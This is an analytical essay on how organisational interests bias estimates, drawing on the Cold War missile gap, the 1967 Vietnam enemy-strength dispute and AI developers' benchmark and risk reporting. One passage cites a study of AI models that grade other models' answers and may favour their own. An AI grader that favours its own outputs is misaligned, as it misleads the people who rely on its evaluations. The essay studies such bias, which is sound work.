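# How organisational interests bias assessments of capability and risk, from Cold War intelligence to AI developers

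## How an organisation's interest shows in its estimates

Intelligence agencies estimate how many missiles a rival state has, armed services report how well their weapons work, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) publish figures on how capable and how dangerous their systems are. All of them make errors, which can be random or lean in one direction. Suppose the true value is 100. Estimates of 88, 109, 97 and 106 err at random on both sides of it, and their average is exactly 100. Estimates of 118, 131, 125 and 122 all err upward, so their average, 124, is also too high. An organisation that gains from a high estimate has a reason to produce the second pattern, but it is hard to tell whether that gain caused it.

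An organisation's *interest* in an estimate is what it gains or loses if others accept it, such as budget, sales, permission to release a product, or reputation. The *signed error* is the estimate minus the true value. To *inflate* a capability or risk is to estimate it as higher than the evidence supports, and to *deflate* it is to estimate it as lower. The *interest effect* is the part of the error that follows the assessor's interest and would change if that interest changed. This effect is hard to establish because it requires comparing the organisation's estimate with the one it would have made under other incentives, which nobody can observe.

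Scholars of intelligence call the government version of the problem "politicisation". Paul Pillar, who spent 28 years at the CIA, defines it in *The Perils of Politicization* (2010) as a compromise of objectivity, in intelligence or in its use, that serves policy or political aims. He attributes it more to structure than to character, because intelligence services exist to serve policymakers and work in organisations that policymakers head. A test team inside an AI company has much the same relationship with the executives who want to ship the product.

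### Which direction serves whom

Interest can push an estimate up or down, and the assessor may be judging a rival's system or its own.

| | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|
| **A rival's system** | Serves agencies whose budget depends on the threat, and companies that want subsidies or lighter rules to stay ahead | Serves a government or command that wants to show its policy is working, and a company that wants investors to believe in its lead |
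| **One's own system** | Serves anyone selling the system or defending its funding; a warning about its power can also advertise it | Serves a developer that needs a dangerous ability to fall below the level at which it promised to hold the system back |

The US Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s belong in the top left cell. One organisation can sit in several cells at once. An AI developer may want the same model to score high on programming and low on help with weapons. It may also have conflicting interests, since a frightening claim about its own model brings publicity and perhaps regulation too. Anyone who alleges bias therefore has to name the quantity being estimated and the direction of the expected bias before looking at the error, because afterwards, with enough imagination, one can find an interest to match any mistake.

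A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. A model's score depends partly on *elicitation*, the effort (prompts, tools, attempts, extra training) testers put into getting it to show what it can do. It also depends on the *harness*, the software around the model during a test, which sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. Some developers have set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will add safeguards or hold a model back. A *system card* is the report of test results and safety judgements that a developer publishes with a model. An *outside evaluator* is a body other than the developer that tests the model or reviews the developer's safety claims.

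### Four parts of an estimate

A simple model separates the things that can make an estimate differ from the truth:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{truth} + \text{shared error} + \text{interest effect} + \text{noise}$$

*Shared error* is the part of an estimate's error that is common to all assessors of a target, whatever their interests. It arises, for example, when every analyst works from the same poor photographs or every tester uses a benchmark with mistakes in its answer key. Noise is variation that averages out to zero.

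Now let two assessors, A and B, estimate the same target. Write $E$ for an estimate, $I$ for an interest effect and $N$ for noise. Subtract one estimate from the other, and the truth and the shared error both drop out:

$$E_A - E_B = (I_A - I_B) + (N_A - N_B)$$

Suppose a rival has 100 missiles and two organisations, A and B, estimate the number. Their sources lead both to overcount by 40. A's interest adds another 60, while B has no stake. With small random errors, A reports 203 and B reports 138. The gap is 65, close to the 60 that A's interest added, and an observer can compute it without knowing the true number. One gap could be luck, but averaging the gaps over many pairs of estimates shrinks the random error, roughly by the square root of the number of pairs, and a steady difference remains.

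B seems the more reasonable of the two in this example, but its estimate is still 38 too high. Almost all of that is error it shares with A, which can be detected only by comparing the estimates with the true value. The gap between A and B also measures only the difference between the effects of their interests, not the size of either effect. If B had wanted a low answer, the gap would overstate A's inflation. If B had shared A's stake, the gap might vanish even though both estimates were badly wrong.

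Election polling is a close parallel, and its estimates can be checked against the result on a known date. *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (2016) splits a poll's error into a lasting bias of the pollster (the "house effect"), a bias that all pollsters share in a given election, a trend over time, and an error specific to the poll. It lists pollsters adjusting their figures to fit in with everyone else's as one possible cause of the shared bias. In the model above, if B moves its estimate towards A's because A is influential, part of A's interest effect becomes shared error, and the gap between the estimates narrows without either becoming more accurate.

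### Why a gap that fits the interest is not proof

Pollsters' estimates also differ for reasons that need not involve any interest in the result. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) attributes house effects to differences in survey method and question wording. The gap between A and B therefore contains a further term for steady differences of method, which is included with interest in the four-part model unless someone separates the two.

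*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of AI models that grade other models' answers, shows how easily favouritism can be confused with other preferences. It tests whether a model favours its own answers by comparing its grades with human ones. If a model writes long answers and grades long answers more generously than people do, it can appear to favour its own work even when it doesn't. If its own answers are short, the same preference for length can hide real favouritism.

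The effect of interest is harder to isolate among organisations, because interest tends to coincide with access to information, expertise and prior belief. An air force employs the people who know most about missiles. A developer has engineers who know how to get the best out of its model, so its higher score may be more accurate, and an outsider's lower score may reflect weak elicitation. People who already believe a threat is grave are also more likely to take a job countering it. Each of these factors would produce a gap in the direction of the interest, and some or all of that gap would remain without the interest. Pillar concedes that very few instances of politicisation can ever be proven, since nobody can show what the same service would have written in a different policy environment. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the political scientist Robert Jervis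 thinks critics allege politicisation too easily.

### Evidence that narrows it down

Errors in the same direction over many years are some evidence that an organisation's interest is biasing its estimates. If each error were independent and equally likely to fall either way, the chance of ten in a row falling in a direction named beforehand would be 1 in 1,024. Real estimates are not fully independent, because analysts carry forward the previous year's method and number, and an error shared across years would produce the same run. The pattern is stronger evidence when other assessors of the same target do not show it.

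An estimate that changes when the organisation's interest changes is even better evidence. The change can be measured by subtracting the gap between A's and B's estimates before A's stake changed from the gap afterwards. The true value and any shared error cancel within each gap, even if the target has grown, and the subtraction removes steady differences of method. The result is the change in the effects of interest, plus noise, provided that A did not get new sources or methods at the same time.

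Jervis applied a related test to American intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, he argued that politicised assessments should converge on the administration's preferences, and that assessments of links between Iraq and terrorism never did. This is fair evidence against a general habit of giving way, but weaker evidence about any other estimate from the same period. On Pillar's account, resisting pressure on one question makes a service more likely to yield on the next, because it can sustain only so many bureaucratic fights. He holds that the fights over terrorist links left intelligence officers less willing to raise doubts about Iraqi weapons.

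Insiders sometimes explain what motivated their estimates. Warner (2019), in *Politicization and Advantage*, describes how CIA economists wrongly maintained for years that North Vietnam was not shipping arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. A CIA historian later interviewed participants and found that some had been determined not to give the Pentagon or the White House an excuse to widen the war. Such testimony can reveal motives, which comparing numbers cannot, but Warner warns that people who allege politicisation often have agendas of their own, and that those they accuse deny it. Even friendly interviews can be distorted, though more mildly. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who build AI safety benchmarks, lists its participants' desire to appear competent among its possible sources of bias.

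The remaining check is for someone with no stake in the result to repeat the measurement. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) treats self-evaluation as a potential conflict of interest and proposes that an independent evaluator re-run 2% of submitted results from the same fixed materials, flagging any that differ by more than the reported margin of error. Because only the person running the test changes, a re-run is well suited to catching misreported scores, but it also reproduces any bias in the test's design. An evaluator who designs a new test avoids that problem, but the results may then differ because the methods do.

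### The routes from interest to number

Pillar compares an intelligence judgement to a sliding lever that a subtle influence can nudge, rather than the two-position switch people commonly imagine. Influence can shift a judgement in at least six places.

1. *What is counted.* An assessor can leave a category out of a total by definition and put the fuller picture in a footnote. With an AI model, the choice might be whether a task solved on the fifth attempt counts as solved.
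2. *Which assumption fills a gap.* If analysts can see ten factories and not what comes out of them, assuming full production in place of half doubles the estimate, and nobody has disputed a single photograph.
3. *How hard anyone looks.* Pillar describes managers who ask tougher questions of unwelcome drafts and send them back more often. The same asymmetry appears when a developer tries fifty prompts to raise a programming score and one to probe for a dangerous skill.
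4. *Which result is published.* *Selective disclosure* means publishing true results chosen because they are favourable and withholding the others.
5. *Where the threshold is set.* The same measurement counts as dangerous or acceptable depending on the line, and an organisation that draws or interprets the line after seeing the result has a free hand.
6. *How the summary is worded.* "True, with these exceptions" and "false, with those exceptions" can be logically identical, as Pillar points out, and leave opposite impressions.

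The third route can bias an organisation's estimates even if nobody deliberately skews a number. Suppose first drafts err by +10 or −10 with equal chance, and reviewers, who like high answers, let every high one through but catch and correct half of the low ones. The average error is then +2.5, even though each correction made an estimate more accurate. Choosing which questions to ask has a similar effect. Pillar cites the Bush administration's repeated requests to look for links between Iraq and al-Qaida, and argues that however scrupulous each search was, the volume of material it turned up suggested a link.

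Small biases also compound. Six successive increases of 5% raise an estimate by 34%, though a reviewer who examined any one of them would probably find it defensible. Estimates are most vulnerable to this where evidence is weakest, because there is no strong argument to counter a slight preference.

### Orders, motivated reasoning and hiring

People in quite different states of mind can produce the same bias. The crudest cause is an order from above. In Lawfare, a former analyst admits giving in to a four-star general. Pillar nevertheless thinks direct pressure accounts for only a small share of politicisation and often fails, because it breaks the rules so plainly that analysts find it relatively easy to resist.

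Far more often, according to Pillar, analysts simply know what their superiors want to hear, because they have seen which papers drew compliments and which drew a cutting remark. War on the Rocks, summarising the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, lists this slow learning from repeated negative reactions as a type of politicisation separate from deliberate alteration. Much of it is motivated reasoning, in which a person sincerely finds the convenient argument more convincing. Pillar says officers make many of these adjustments without recognising them.

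An organisation can also end up with staff who already agree with it, because of whom it hires and promotes and who chooses to apply, so nobody has to bend their judgement. President Nixon suspected something like this at the CIA. Henry Kissinger recalled that Nixon regarded the agency as a refuge for intellectuals opposed to him. Pillar thinks that analysts seldom slant their work towards their own politics, because objectivity is part of their professional identity and slanting would be self-destructive. Warner is not persuaded, arguing that pressure from above is also risky and self-defeating, yet hardly rare.

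Orders may leave memos and witnesses that an inquiry can find, but an inquiry that finds no orders has not ruled out the other two kinds of influence. Selection of staff can defeat even the best test on the list, because if the organisation's interest reverses this year, the people it hired under the old one will still hold their beliefs, and the estimates may take a decade to change.

### What to make of silence

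Selective disclosure leaves the published numbers true, so checking them won't reveal it. Economists have worked out when readers can infer what was withheld. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller knows the number, and the seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box with a blank label is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore discloses how many there are, a result that economists call *unravelling*.

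Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general version, in which a salesman holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but falsify none. Because he can always disclose everything, he will only make a report that leaves the buyer valuing the product at least as highly as full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives cannot overvalue the product on average. Since the buyer's valuation is never below the fully informed one and equals it on average, the two must always be equal, so the salesman gains nothing by concealing data.

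Milgrom notes that his proof assumes the buyer can verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". He also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one. A reader who knows how many benchmarks a developer ran can sensibly read its table of eight scores in the same way, so far as the scores are comparable.

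Usually one does not, and this is the gap that Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, opened in the theory. As *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) summarises the result, when readers are unsure whether the sender has any evidence, a sender with bad evidence can keep quiet and pass for one with none. An invented example gives the size of the effect. Let test results spread evenly from 0 to 100, and let readers put the chance that a developer ran the test at three in four. The developer publishes any result above 33 and hides the rest. Half of the silent developers then never ran the test, and their models would average 50; the other half are hiding results that average about 17. A reader's fair guess on meeting silence is 33, which is exactly the point where publishing stops paying. In general, if $p$ is the chance that the developer holds a result, the cut-off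 is

$$100 \times \frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}$$

At $p = 0.99$ it falls to 9, and at $p = 1$ to zero, which is Grossman's empty box. Much therefore depends on whether outsiders know which tests an organisation ran. The cost of publishing can also keep weaker results unpublished, as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes in its review of this literature.

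The timing of a disclosure sometimes shows that managers had withheld the information earlier. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, point to managers who release information only after investors have learned bad news independently, to show that matters are less bad than feared.

Many readers do not reason the way this theory requires. In a simple laboratory disclosure game, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*) found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been shown.

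## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961: one Soviet force, several American estimates

Between 1957 and 1961 the American intelligence services repeatedly estimated how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, the Soviet Union had and would soon have. Their estimates fed public fear of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead large enough for a surprise attack that would destroy American bombers on the ground. The United States turned out to be ahead. The case is unusually useful for studying bias because services with different stakes signed the same documents and stated their disagreements in numbers, and analysts later established the true number.

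### Who signed, and what they stood to gain

The figures appeared in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which gave the government's agreed judgement on a foreign intelligence question. The Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA, submitted each estimate, and the intelligence chiefs on the United States Intelligence Board approved it. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), numbered NIE 11-8-59, lists the intelligence chiefs of the State Department, Army, Navy, Air Force and Joint Staff among those who concurred. A member who disagreed could add a footnote, under his job title, giving his own figures and reasons.

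The Air Force flew the nuclear bombers and was building the Atlas and Titan missiles. At a forum transcribed in the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan said the Air Force had a vested interest in finding as many Soviet missiles and bombers as it could, since each one was a reason to buy more American ones. The Army had no long-range nuclear role and would get no money from a missile race. The Navy was about to gain such a role with Polaris, a missile launched from submarines. In a paper on weapons programmes, the Navy called Atlas highly vulnerable and recommended cancelling as many of the last six Atlas sites as was economically feasible.

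The Navy's interest was less clear-cut than the Army's. A small Soviet force would have weakened the case for Atlas and left more money for the Navy's own programmes, but a large one would have made fixed Atlas sites look even more vulnerable and submarines hidden at sea look like a better investment.

The CIA had no missiles to fund, but it wanted a reputation in military analysis, which the services regarded as their own territory. The historian John Prados told the forum that he had heard this from Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who wrote many of the estimates. That ambition gave the agency a reason to differ from the Air Force, though not to prefer any particular number.

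### The forecasts for mid-1963

*Closing the Missile Gap*, a history from inside the CIA by Parkinson and Potter, compares the forecasts in NIE 11-8-59 with the number of launchers that later analysis established. The forecast for mid-1963, when the true number was 91, can be followed through three more estimates: NIE 11-8-60 (the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*), NIE 11-8-61 (the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, 1961) and NIE 11-8/1-61 (the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*).

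| Estimate | Main estimate | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-8-59 (February 1960) | 350–450 | no dissent | 640 |
| NIE 11-8-60 (August 1960) | 400 (CIA director) | 200 | 700 |
| NIE 11-8-61 (June 1961) | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 |
| NIE 11-8/1-61 (September 1961) | 75–125 | no dissent | 250 |

All these figures count launchers, or missiles on launchers, and leave out missiles in storage. An advance copy of the first estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, gives both counts. The Air Force expected 800 missiles in all, 640 of them on launchers, while the majority expected 450 to 560, with 350 to 450 on launchers. Comparing the Air Force's 800 with the majority's 350 to 450 would make the Air Force's estimate look about twice as high, but the like-for-like ratio is about 1.6. Parkinson and Potter describe the August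 1960 figures as forces of 400, 700 and 200 ICBMs, but the estimate itself gives them as operational launchers, so they too are comparable with the 91.

The figure of 91 comes from American analysis later in the 1960s, not from a Soviet inventory. Sources disagree slightly about the earliest years. Parkinson and Potter report four launchers in the field in mid-1960, whereas the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives only two missiles deployed by the end of that year. This difference is small compared with the errors in the American estimates.

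### How much of the error interest explains

The August 1960 estimate gives the clearest split, because the Air Force, the Army and Navy, and the CIA director each backed a separate figure. Ratios suit these errors better than differences do, since an analyst who doubles the assumed rate of building roughly doubles the force. The midpoint between the Army and Navy's figure and the Air Force's, on a ratio scale, is their geometric mean:

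$$\sqrt{200 \times 700} \approx 374$$

The Air Force's 700 is 1.87 times that midpoint, and 200 is the midpoint divided by 1.87. The midpoint itself is about 4.1 times the true number. The two forecasts therefore break down as follows:

$$700 \approx 91 \times 4.1 \times 1.87 \qquad\qquad 200 \approx 91 \times 4.1 \div 1.87$$

If the earlier error model multiplies errors instead of adding them, the error shared by all the services is a factor of 4.1 and the interest effect is a factor of 1.87 on each side. By this measure, the shared factor was more than twice the interest factor.

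The split assumes that the services' rival interests biased their estimates equally in opposite directions and that nothing else separated them. If the Army and Navy instead had no bias, the shared error is only a factor of 2.2 (200 divided by 91), and the Air Force's interest accounts for the entire factor of 3.5 between 200 and 700. The shared error equals the effect of the Air Force's interest if a disinterested assessor would have estimated about 252 missiles, and exceeds it if the assessor would have estimated more. The best available guide to that neutral estimate is the CIA director's figure of 400. It implies a shared error of 4.4, with the Air Force's estimate 1.75 times the neutral figure and the Army and Navy's half of it.

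For nearer dates the shared error was far larger. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the previous year's forecasts for mid-1961 as 150 from the CIA, 50 from the Army and Navy, and 200 from the Air Force. The Army and Navy figure is half of 100 and the Air Force figure is double it, but 100 is itself 25 times the true number, which was four. In February 1960 the majority and the Air Force both expected 35 launchers by the middle of that year, nearly nine times too many, so comparing their forecasts would not have revealed the error.

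### Why every service was too high

The error began before the services disagreed. Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, traces it to an earlier scare about bombers. In 1956 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years, partly because American targeting studies suggested it would need about that many to hit its targets in the United States. Then CIA economists studied the tail numbers in photographs of new Bison bombers. They found numbers ending in 0 to 4 but none ending in 5 to 9, and concluded that the factory built bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The bomber forecast collapsed. In November 1957 the official estimate was that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme. Air Force and CIA analysts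 both accepted it. At the Kennedy Library forum, Kaplan pointed out that the figure of 500 had moved from bombers to missiles.

These early forecasts described what the Soviet Union could build. In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that earlier figures had dealt with theoretical capability and the new ones with what the Soviet Union probably would do. The Arms Control Association blames much of the public alarm on comparisons between a possible Soviet force and the planned American one. But the February 1960 forecast of the probable Soviet force was still more than four times too high. The analysts had no direct evidence of Soviet plans, so they relied partly on calculations of how many missiles a Soviet planner would need for various purposes. The low end of their range assumed the output of one factory and the high end that of two. By August they admitted that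 the requirement calculations varied too much to be a reliable guide, yet the CIA director's 400 was exactly the middle of the old range.

The worst technical mistake was assuming that the Soviet Union would widely deploy the SS-6, its first ICBM. The rocket was powerful and reliable, but its supercooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long and it needed enormous support facilities. According to the September 1961 estimate, Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and to press on with a smaller successor. American analysts didn't know this, and they saw the SS-6 still being tested with no sign of a replacement. Parkinson and Potter call their assumption an analytical mistake made on the strongest evidence available, which seems fair. It affected all the forecasts, including the low ones.

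More photographs might have corrected the mistake sooner. The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed the two main missile test centres but not most of the places where missiles might be deployed. President Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, and they ended for good when Soviet forces shot one down on 1 May 1960. That flight would have photographed the suspected missile complexes at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Without such pictures, analysts who had no evidence of missiles in an area could not tell whether there were none or the area had not been photographed.

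Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the more alarming interpretation. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact. The historian Tim Naftali told the forum that Khrushchev was bluffing because he knew he was behind and feared that the United States would take advantage. Prados added that the Soviet Union had recruited an American army officer with access to the estimates, so Khrushchev could find out what American intelligence believed.

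### The Air Force's list of sites

Early in 1960 the Air Force held an extensive list of suspected launch sites that it had not shared with the other services. It briefed the Intelligence Board on its higher forecast, probably in late February, without giving the underlying data to the interagency committee on missiles. The committee's chairman, Colonel Earl McFarland, was an Air Force officer, but he asked his own service for a written version of the briefing with its graphics, a request Parkinson and Potter liken to a summons. The Air Force eventually supplied the list.

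By 4 April a working group had assessed about 95 possible locations. It confirmed one, the known test range at Tyuratam, rated none as probable and four as possible, and left twelve undetermined. It judged the rest, nearly 80, doubtful or negative. One of the four possible sites, Plesetsk, turned out to be an SS-6 complex, so the list had some value. But while the Air Force kept it private, nobody else could see how weak most of the entries were, and the board had received the favourable conclusion before it received the evidence.

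The services still disagreed after the review. In August the Air Force raised its forecast for mid-1963 from 640 to 700. Parkinson and Potter say that the rest of the intelligence community made substantial reductions that year, but for mid-1963 only the Army and Navy clearly did so. The Air Force maintained that the search was missing evidence. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day describes its analysts and generals arguing that large numbers of missiles could be wherever the U-2 had not flown.

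The CIA had a partial answer to this. Roland Inlow, who led its missile branch, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require as many as 500,000 construction workers and many factories. A programme of that size should have left traces even in places that no aircraft had photographed.

### Satellites, a spy and the last dissent

The evidence began to improve in August 1960, when a satellite in the Corona programme returned the first usable pictures of the Soviet Union from space. That one mission produced more usable photography than all 24 U-2 flights. Another mission photographed an ICBM site in December. Analysts also slowly pieced together reports of a disaster at Tyuratam in October 1960, when a new type of missile exploded. Tests early in 1961 confirmed that a second generation of missiles was on its way, which gave the Soviet Union a reason not to build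 many SS-6s.

Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence spying for Britain and the United States, first met his handlers in April 1961. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that the great ICBM programme Khrushchev boasted of was practically non-existent. His word alone was not enough to overturn the estimates, but it fitted the absence of missile sites. The main estimate fell in June, though the armed services still interpreted the evidence very differently.

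| Mid-year | Main estimate, June 1961 | State Department | Army and Navy | Air Force | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 50–100 | 75–125 | "a few" | at least 120 | 4 |
| 1962 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 50–100 | 300 | 38 |
| 1963 | 150–300 | 200–450 | 100–200 | 550 | 91 |

The Air Force projected that the Soviet force would reach 1,450 launchers in 1966. The Army and Navy estimated the existing force correctly, though their projection for 1963 was too high. All the other estimates of the existing force were at least twelve times too high.

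Satellite pictures taken that June and July showed two ICBM complexes and ruled out many suspected sites. In September the Intelligence Board cut its estimate of the current force to 10–25 launchers and its forecast for mid-1963 to 75–125, a range that contained the true figure. Only the Air Force dissented, now estimating about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and about 250 in mid-1963.

The Air Force responded to the photographs. Between June and September it cut its mid-1963 forecast by a factor of 2.2, and the middle of the main range fell by the same factor. The Air Force's forecast therefore remained about 2.6 times the main estimate. By September the error that the forecasts shared had almost gone, but whatever had raised the Air Force's forecast above everyone else's was still raising it.

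### Whether the Air Force sincerely saw the Soviet Union differently

The Air Force justified its figures by its view of Soviet aims, which implied a larger missile force. In February 1960 its intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, did not dispute that the Soviet missile programme fell short of a crash effort, but he disagreed with the majority about its purpose. The majority thought the Soviet Union wanted enough missiles to deter an American attack, or to strike first if one seemed imminent. Walsh thought it wanted "decisive military superiority", enough to force its will on the United States or to destroy it as a world power.

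His forecast fits this explanation, because a disagreement about ultimate aims should widen with time. His figure for mid-1960 matched the majority's, his 185 for mid-1961 lay within the majority's range of 140 to 200, and he exceeded that range only from mid-1962. But a concern for budgets could produce the same pattern, because American missiles ordered in 1960 would have to face the Soviet force of later years.

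A better comparison is with the State Department, which had no missile programme but also gave a high estimate. On a ratio scale, the midpoint of its June 1961 range for mid-1963 was 300, compared with 212 for the main estimate and 550 for the Air Force, which put the department a little over a third of the way from the majority to the Air Force. This is only one set of figures, and the department by then served a president who had campaigned on the missile gap. Still, it suggests that an assessor could arrive at a fairly high number without an interest in buying missiles. Kaplan, who is critical of the Air Force's position, says that nearly everyone in American intelligence then believed the Soviet Union sought the ability to strike first. Naftali says that Soviet records have since shown this belief to be wrong, but it could still have been sincere.

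Disagreement over Soviet aims does less to explain why estimates of existing forces differed. In June 1961 the Air Force thought there was reasonably good evidence for 10 to 15 operational site complexes. The majority thought so for only two to four, and the Army and Navy found the evidence tenuous even for those. The Air Force also counted 175 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers, while the main estimate had about 150. The Air Force's footnote gave Soviet aims as one reason for believing that at least 120 launchers were already in place, so its view of those aims affected its count. Disagreement over aims also does not easily explain why the Air Force withheld the list of sites or, as Naftali says it did, leaked its estimates to the press.

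Parkinson and Potter write more bluntly that the 36 dissenting footnotes in NIE 11-8-60 supported the short-term interests of the individual services. But their account is a CIA history, and the CIA took part in the dispute. Some of the footnotes also concern points with no obvious connection to a service's budget, such as the Navy's doubt that ten missiles could have been ready on 1 January 1960. The Arms Control Association says more cautiously that the Air Force benefited from inflated estimates but that its motives are difficult to establish.

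The Air Force could have been sincere and still biased. Its stake stayed the same from 1957 to 1961, so its estimates cannot be compared before and after a change in that stake. The argument over Soviet aims was still unsettled in 1976, when an outside panel called Team B took it up again.

The Army's motives were open to the same suspicion, but it had the better argument. In a footnote to NIE 11-8-60, its intelligence chief rightly objected that the majority had dismissed the direct evidence as insufficient, when much of it was evidence that the missiles were not there, and that this led to "unrealistic over-estimation". According to Kaplan, the Army's and Navy's low figures got little attention at the time because people assumed both services had a vested interest in them.

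## The count of enemy forces in Vietnam, 1967

The American command in Vietnam had an incentive to report a small enemy force, because shrinking numbers would show that its campaign was working. The Air Force had the opposite incentive during the missile gap. In 1967 the command kept its count just below 300,000, while CIA analysts thought the real number was about 500,000. Senior officers explained in cables why they wanted the lower figure, which is evidence that most cases of suspected bias lack.

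### What the count was for

The intelligence staff of General William Westmoreland's Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV) kept an *order of battle*, a list of enemy units and their strengths. They added a unit only when the evidence met strict criteria, such as captured prisoners or a certain number of official documents from the unit's headquarters. CIA's *Background Statement on Samuel A. Adams* (1975), which answers a former analyst's charge that the agency suppressed intelligence, contrasts this with an estimate, which also allows for forces that probably exist but that nobody has confirmed. An order of battle therefore tends to undercount enemy forces and lag behind changes in them, even when its compilers have no stake in the result. In June 1966 the CIA suggested that looser criteria might raise MACV's figures by a third.

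MACV measured progress by whether the enemy was losing troops faster than it could replace them. *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a history Harold Ford wrote for the CIA after a long career there, says that in mid-1967 MACV's staff predicted that this *crossover point* would come soon. A larger enemy force would have weakened the claim of progress in two ways, even if monthly losses were the same. If the enemy lost 5,000 more men a month than it gained, an army of 300,000 would last five years, and an army of 500,000 more than eight. The enemy must also have recruited the extra 200,000 men, so MACV's figures for replacements were probably too low as well.

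Both sides thought they had fairly reliable numbers for the regular troops. They disagreed mostly about the irregulars of the Viet Cong, the southern communist insurgents. These included guerrillas, village self-defence militia, secret self-defence groups and units called Assault Youth. MACV listed 112,760 irregulars, but this was clearly not a measurement, because the figure stayed the same through more than 18 months of heavy fighting. George Allen, a CIA analyst who had worked on Vietnam since the 1950s, traced the estimate to a "guesstimate" that his own team had made in Saigon early in 1962.

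Sam Adams, the CIA analyst who later made the accusations, began studying captured documents in 1966. That September he suggested at least doubling the count of irregulars, and by December he put the total enemy force at 600,000. Few colleagues put it that high, but many agreed that the count should rise. In January 1967 George Carver, who advised CIA director Richard Helms on Vietnam, wrote that MACV's total "should be raised, perhaps doubled". In May, when MACV's total was 292,000, the CIA told the State Department that the true figure was probably around 500,000 and might be higher.

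### A ceiling of 300,000

MACV's own specialists were also finding more irregulars. The historian Edwin Moïse's annotated bibliography of the dispute lists a MACV study of 18 May 1967 that greatly increased the estimates of guerrillas and self-defence forces. MACV had included militia in its estimates since 1962, but within about two weeks of the study the idea of dropping the self-defence forces from the order of battle was circulating. By 2 June Adams was writing to Saigon to reject it.

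Colonel Gains Hawkins ran MACV's order-of-battle section. According to Allen, Hawkins told him in July that he personally agreed with the estimate of 500,000, but that "our hands are tied" and the total had to stay within 300,000. By then the Washington agencies were drafting a Special National Intelligence Estimate of enemy strength, SNIE 14.3-67, and their August draft counted the self-defence forces.

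On 20 August General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, cabled Washington to object that including these forces would bring the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, when MACV had been giving the press a figure of about 299,000. "We have been projecting an image of success over the recent months," he wrote, and reporters would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from the increase. He wanted the forces left out entirely. A few days later Admiral Ulysses Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, agreed. As Moïse summarises his cable, Sharp insisted that the new figures not even mention the self-defence forces, because readers who saw them mentioned would work out the higher total.

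Abrams and Washington had nearly the same number for the militia. His figures imply between 121,000 and 132,000. The Washington draft had 120,000 irregulars besides the guerrillas, and a MACV draft study in September put the two self-defence forces at about 120,000. Since the numbers were so close and Abrams's side did not want theirs printed, different information or methods can hardly explain the dispute.

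### Five days in Saigon

The drafters in Washington could not agree with the military, so Helms and General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent a team to Saigon in September. Carver led the team, which included Adams.

On 10 September Carver cabled Helms that MACV's officers were stonewalling, "obviously under orders", and would accept no total above 298,000. He called it an "inescapable conclusion" that Westmoreland had in effect ordered them to stay under 300,000, and added that Robert Komer, who ran the programme to win over the countryside, had encouraged him. The next day MACV's intelligence chief, General Phillip Davidson, told Carver that its figures were a "final offer". Komer objected to putting any number on the irregulars because it "would produce a politically unacceptable total over 400,000". Allen recalled Komer telling Carver over dinner that the true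 figure was "beside the point", since someone at the State Department would leak a high one to the press within hours.

Komer may have changed his mind when he changed jobs. In March 1967, while he still worked at the White House, he complained that MACV underestimated the enemy, according to a meeting record that Ford quotes. He joined Westmoreland's command in May, and in June he warned Carver that a higher count would make the United States look unsuccessful at reducing enemy strength. Organisational interests would produce this kind of change, but this is only one man's case, and his complaint in March is hard to reconcile with the optimism about the war that the same record describes.

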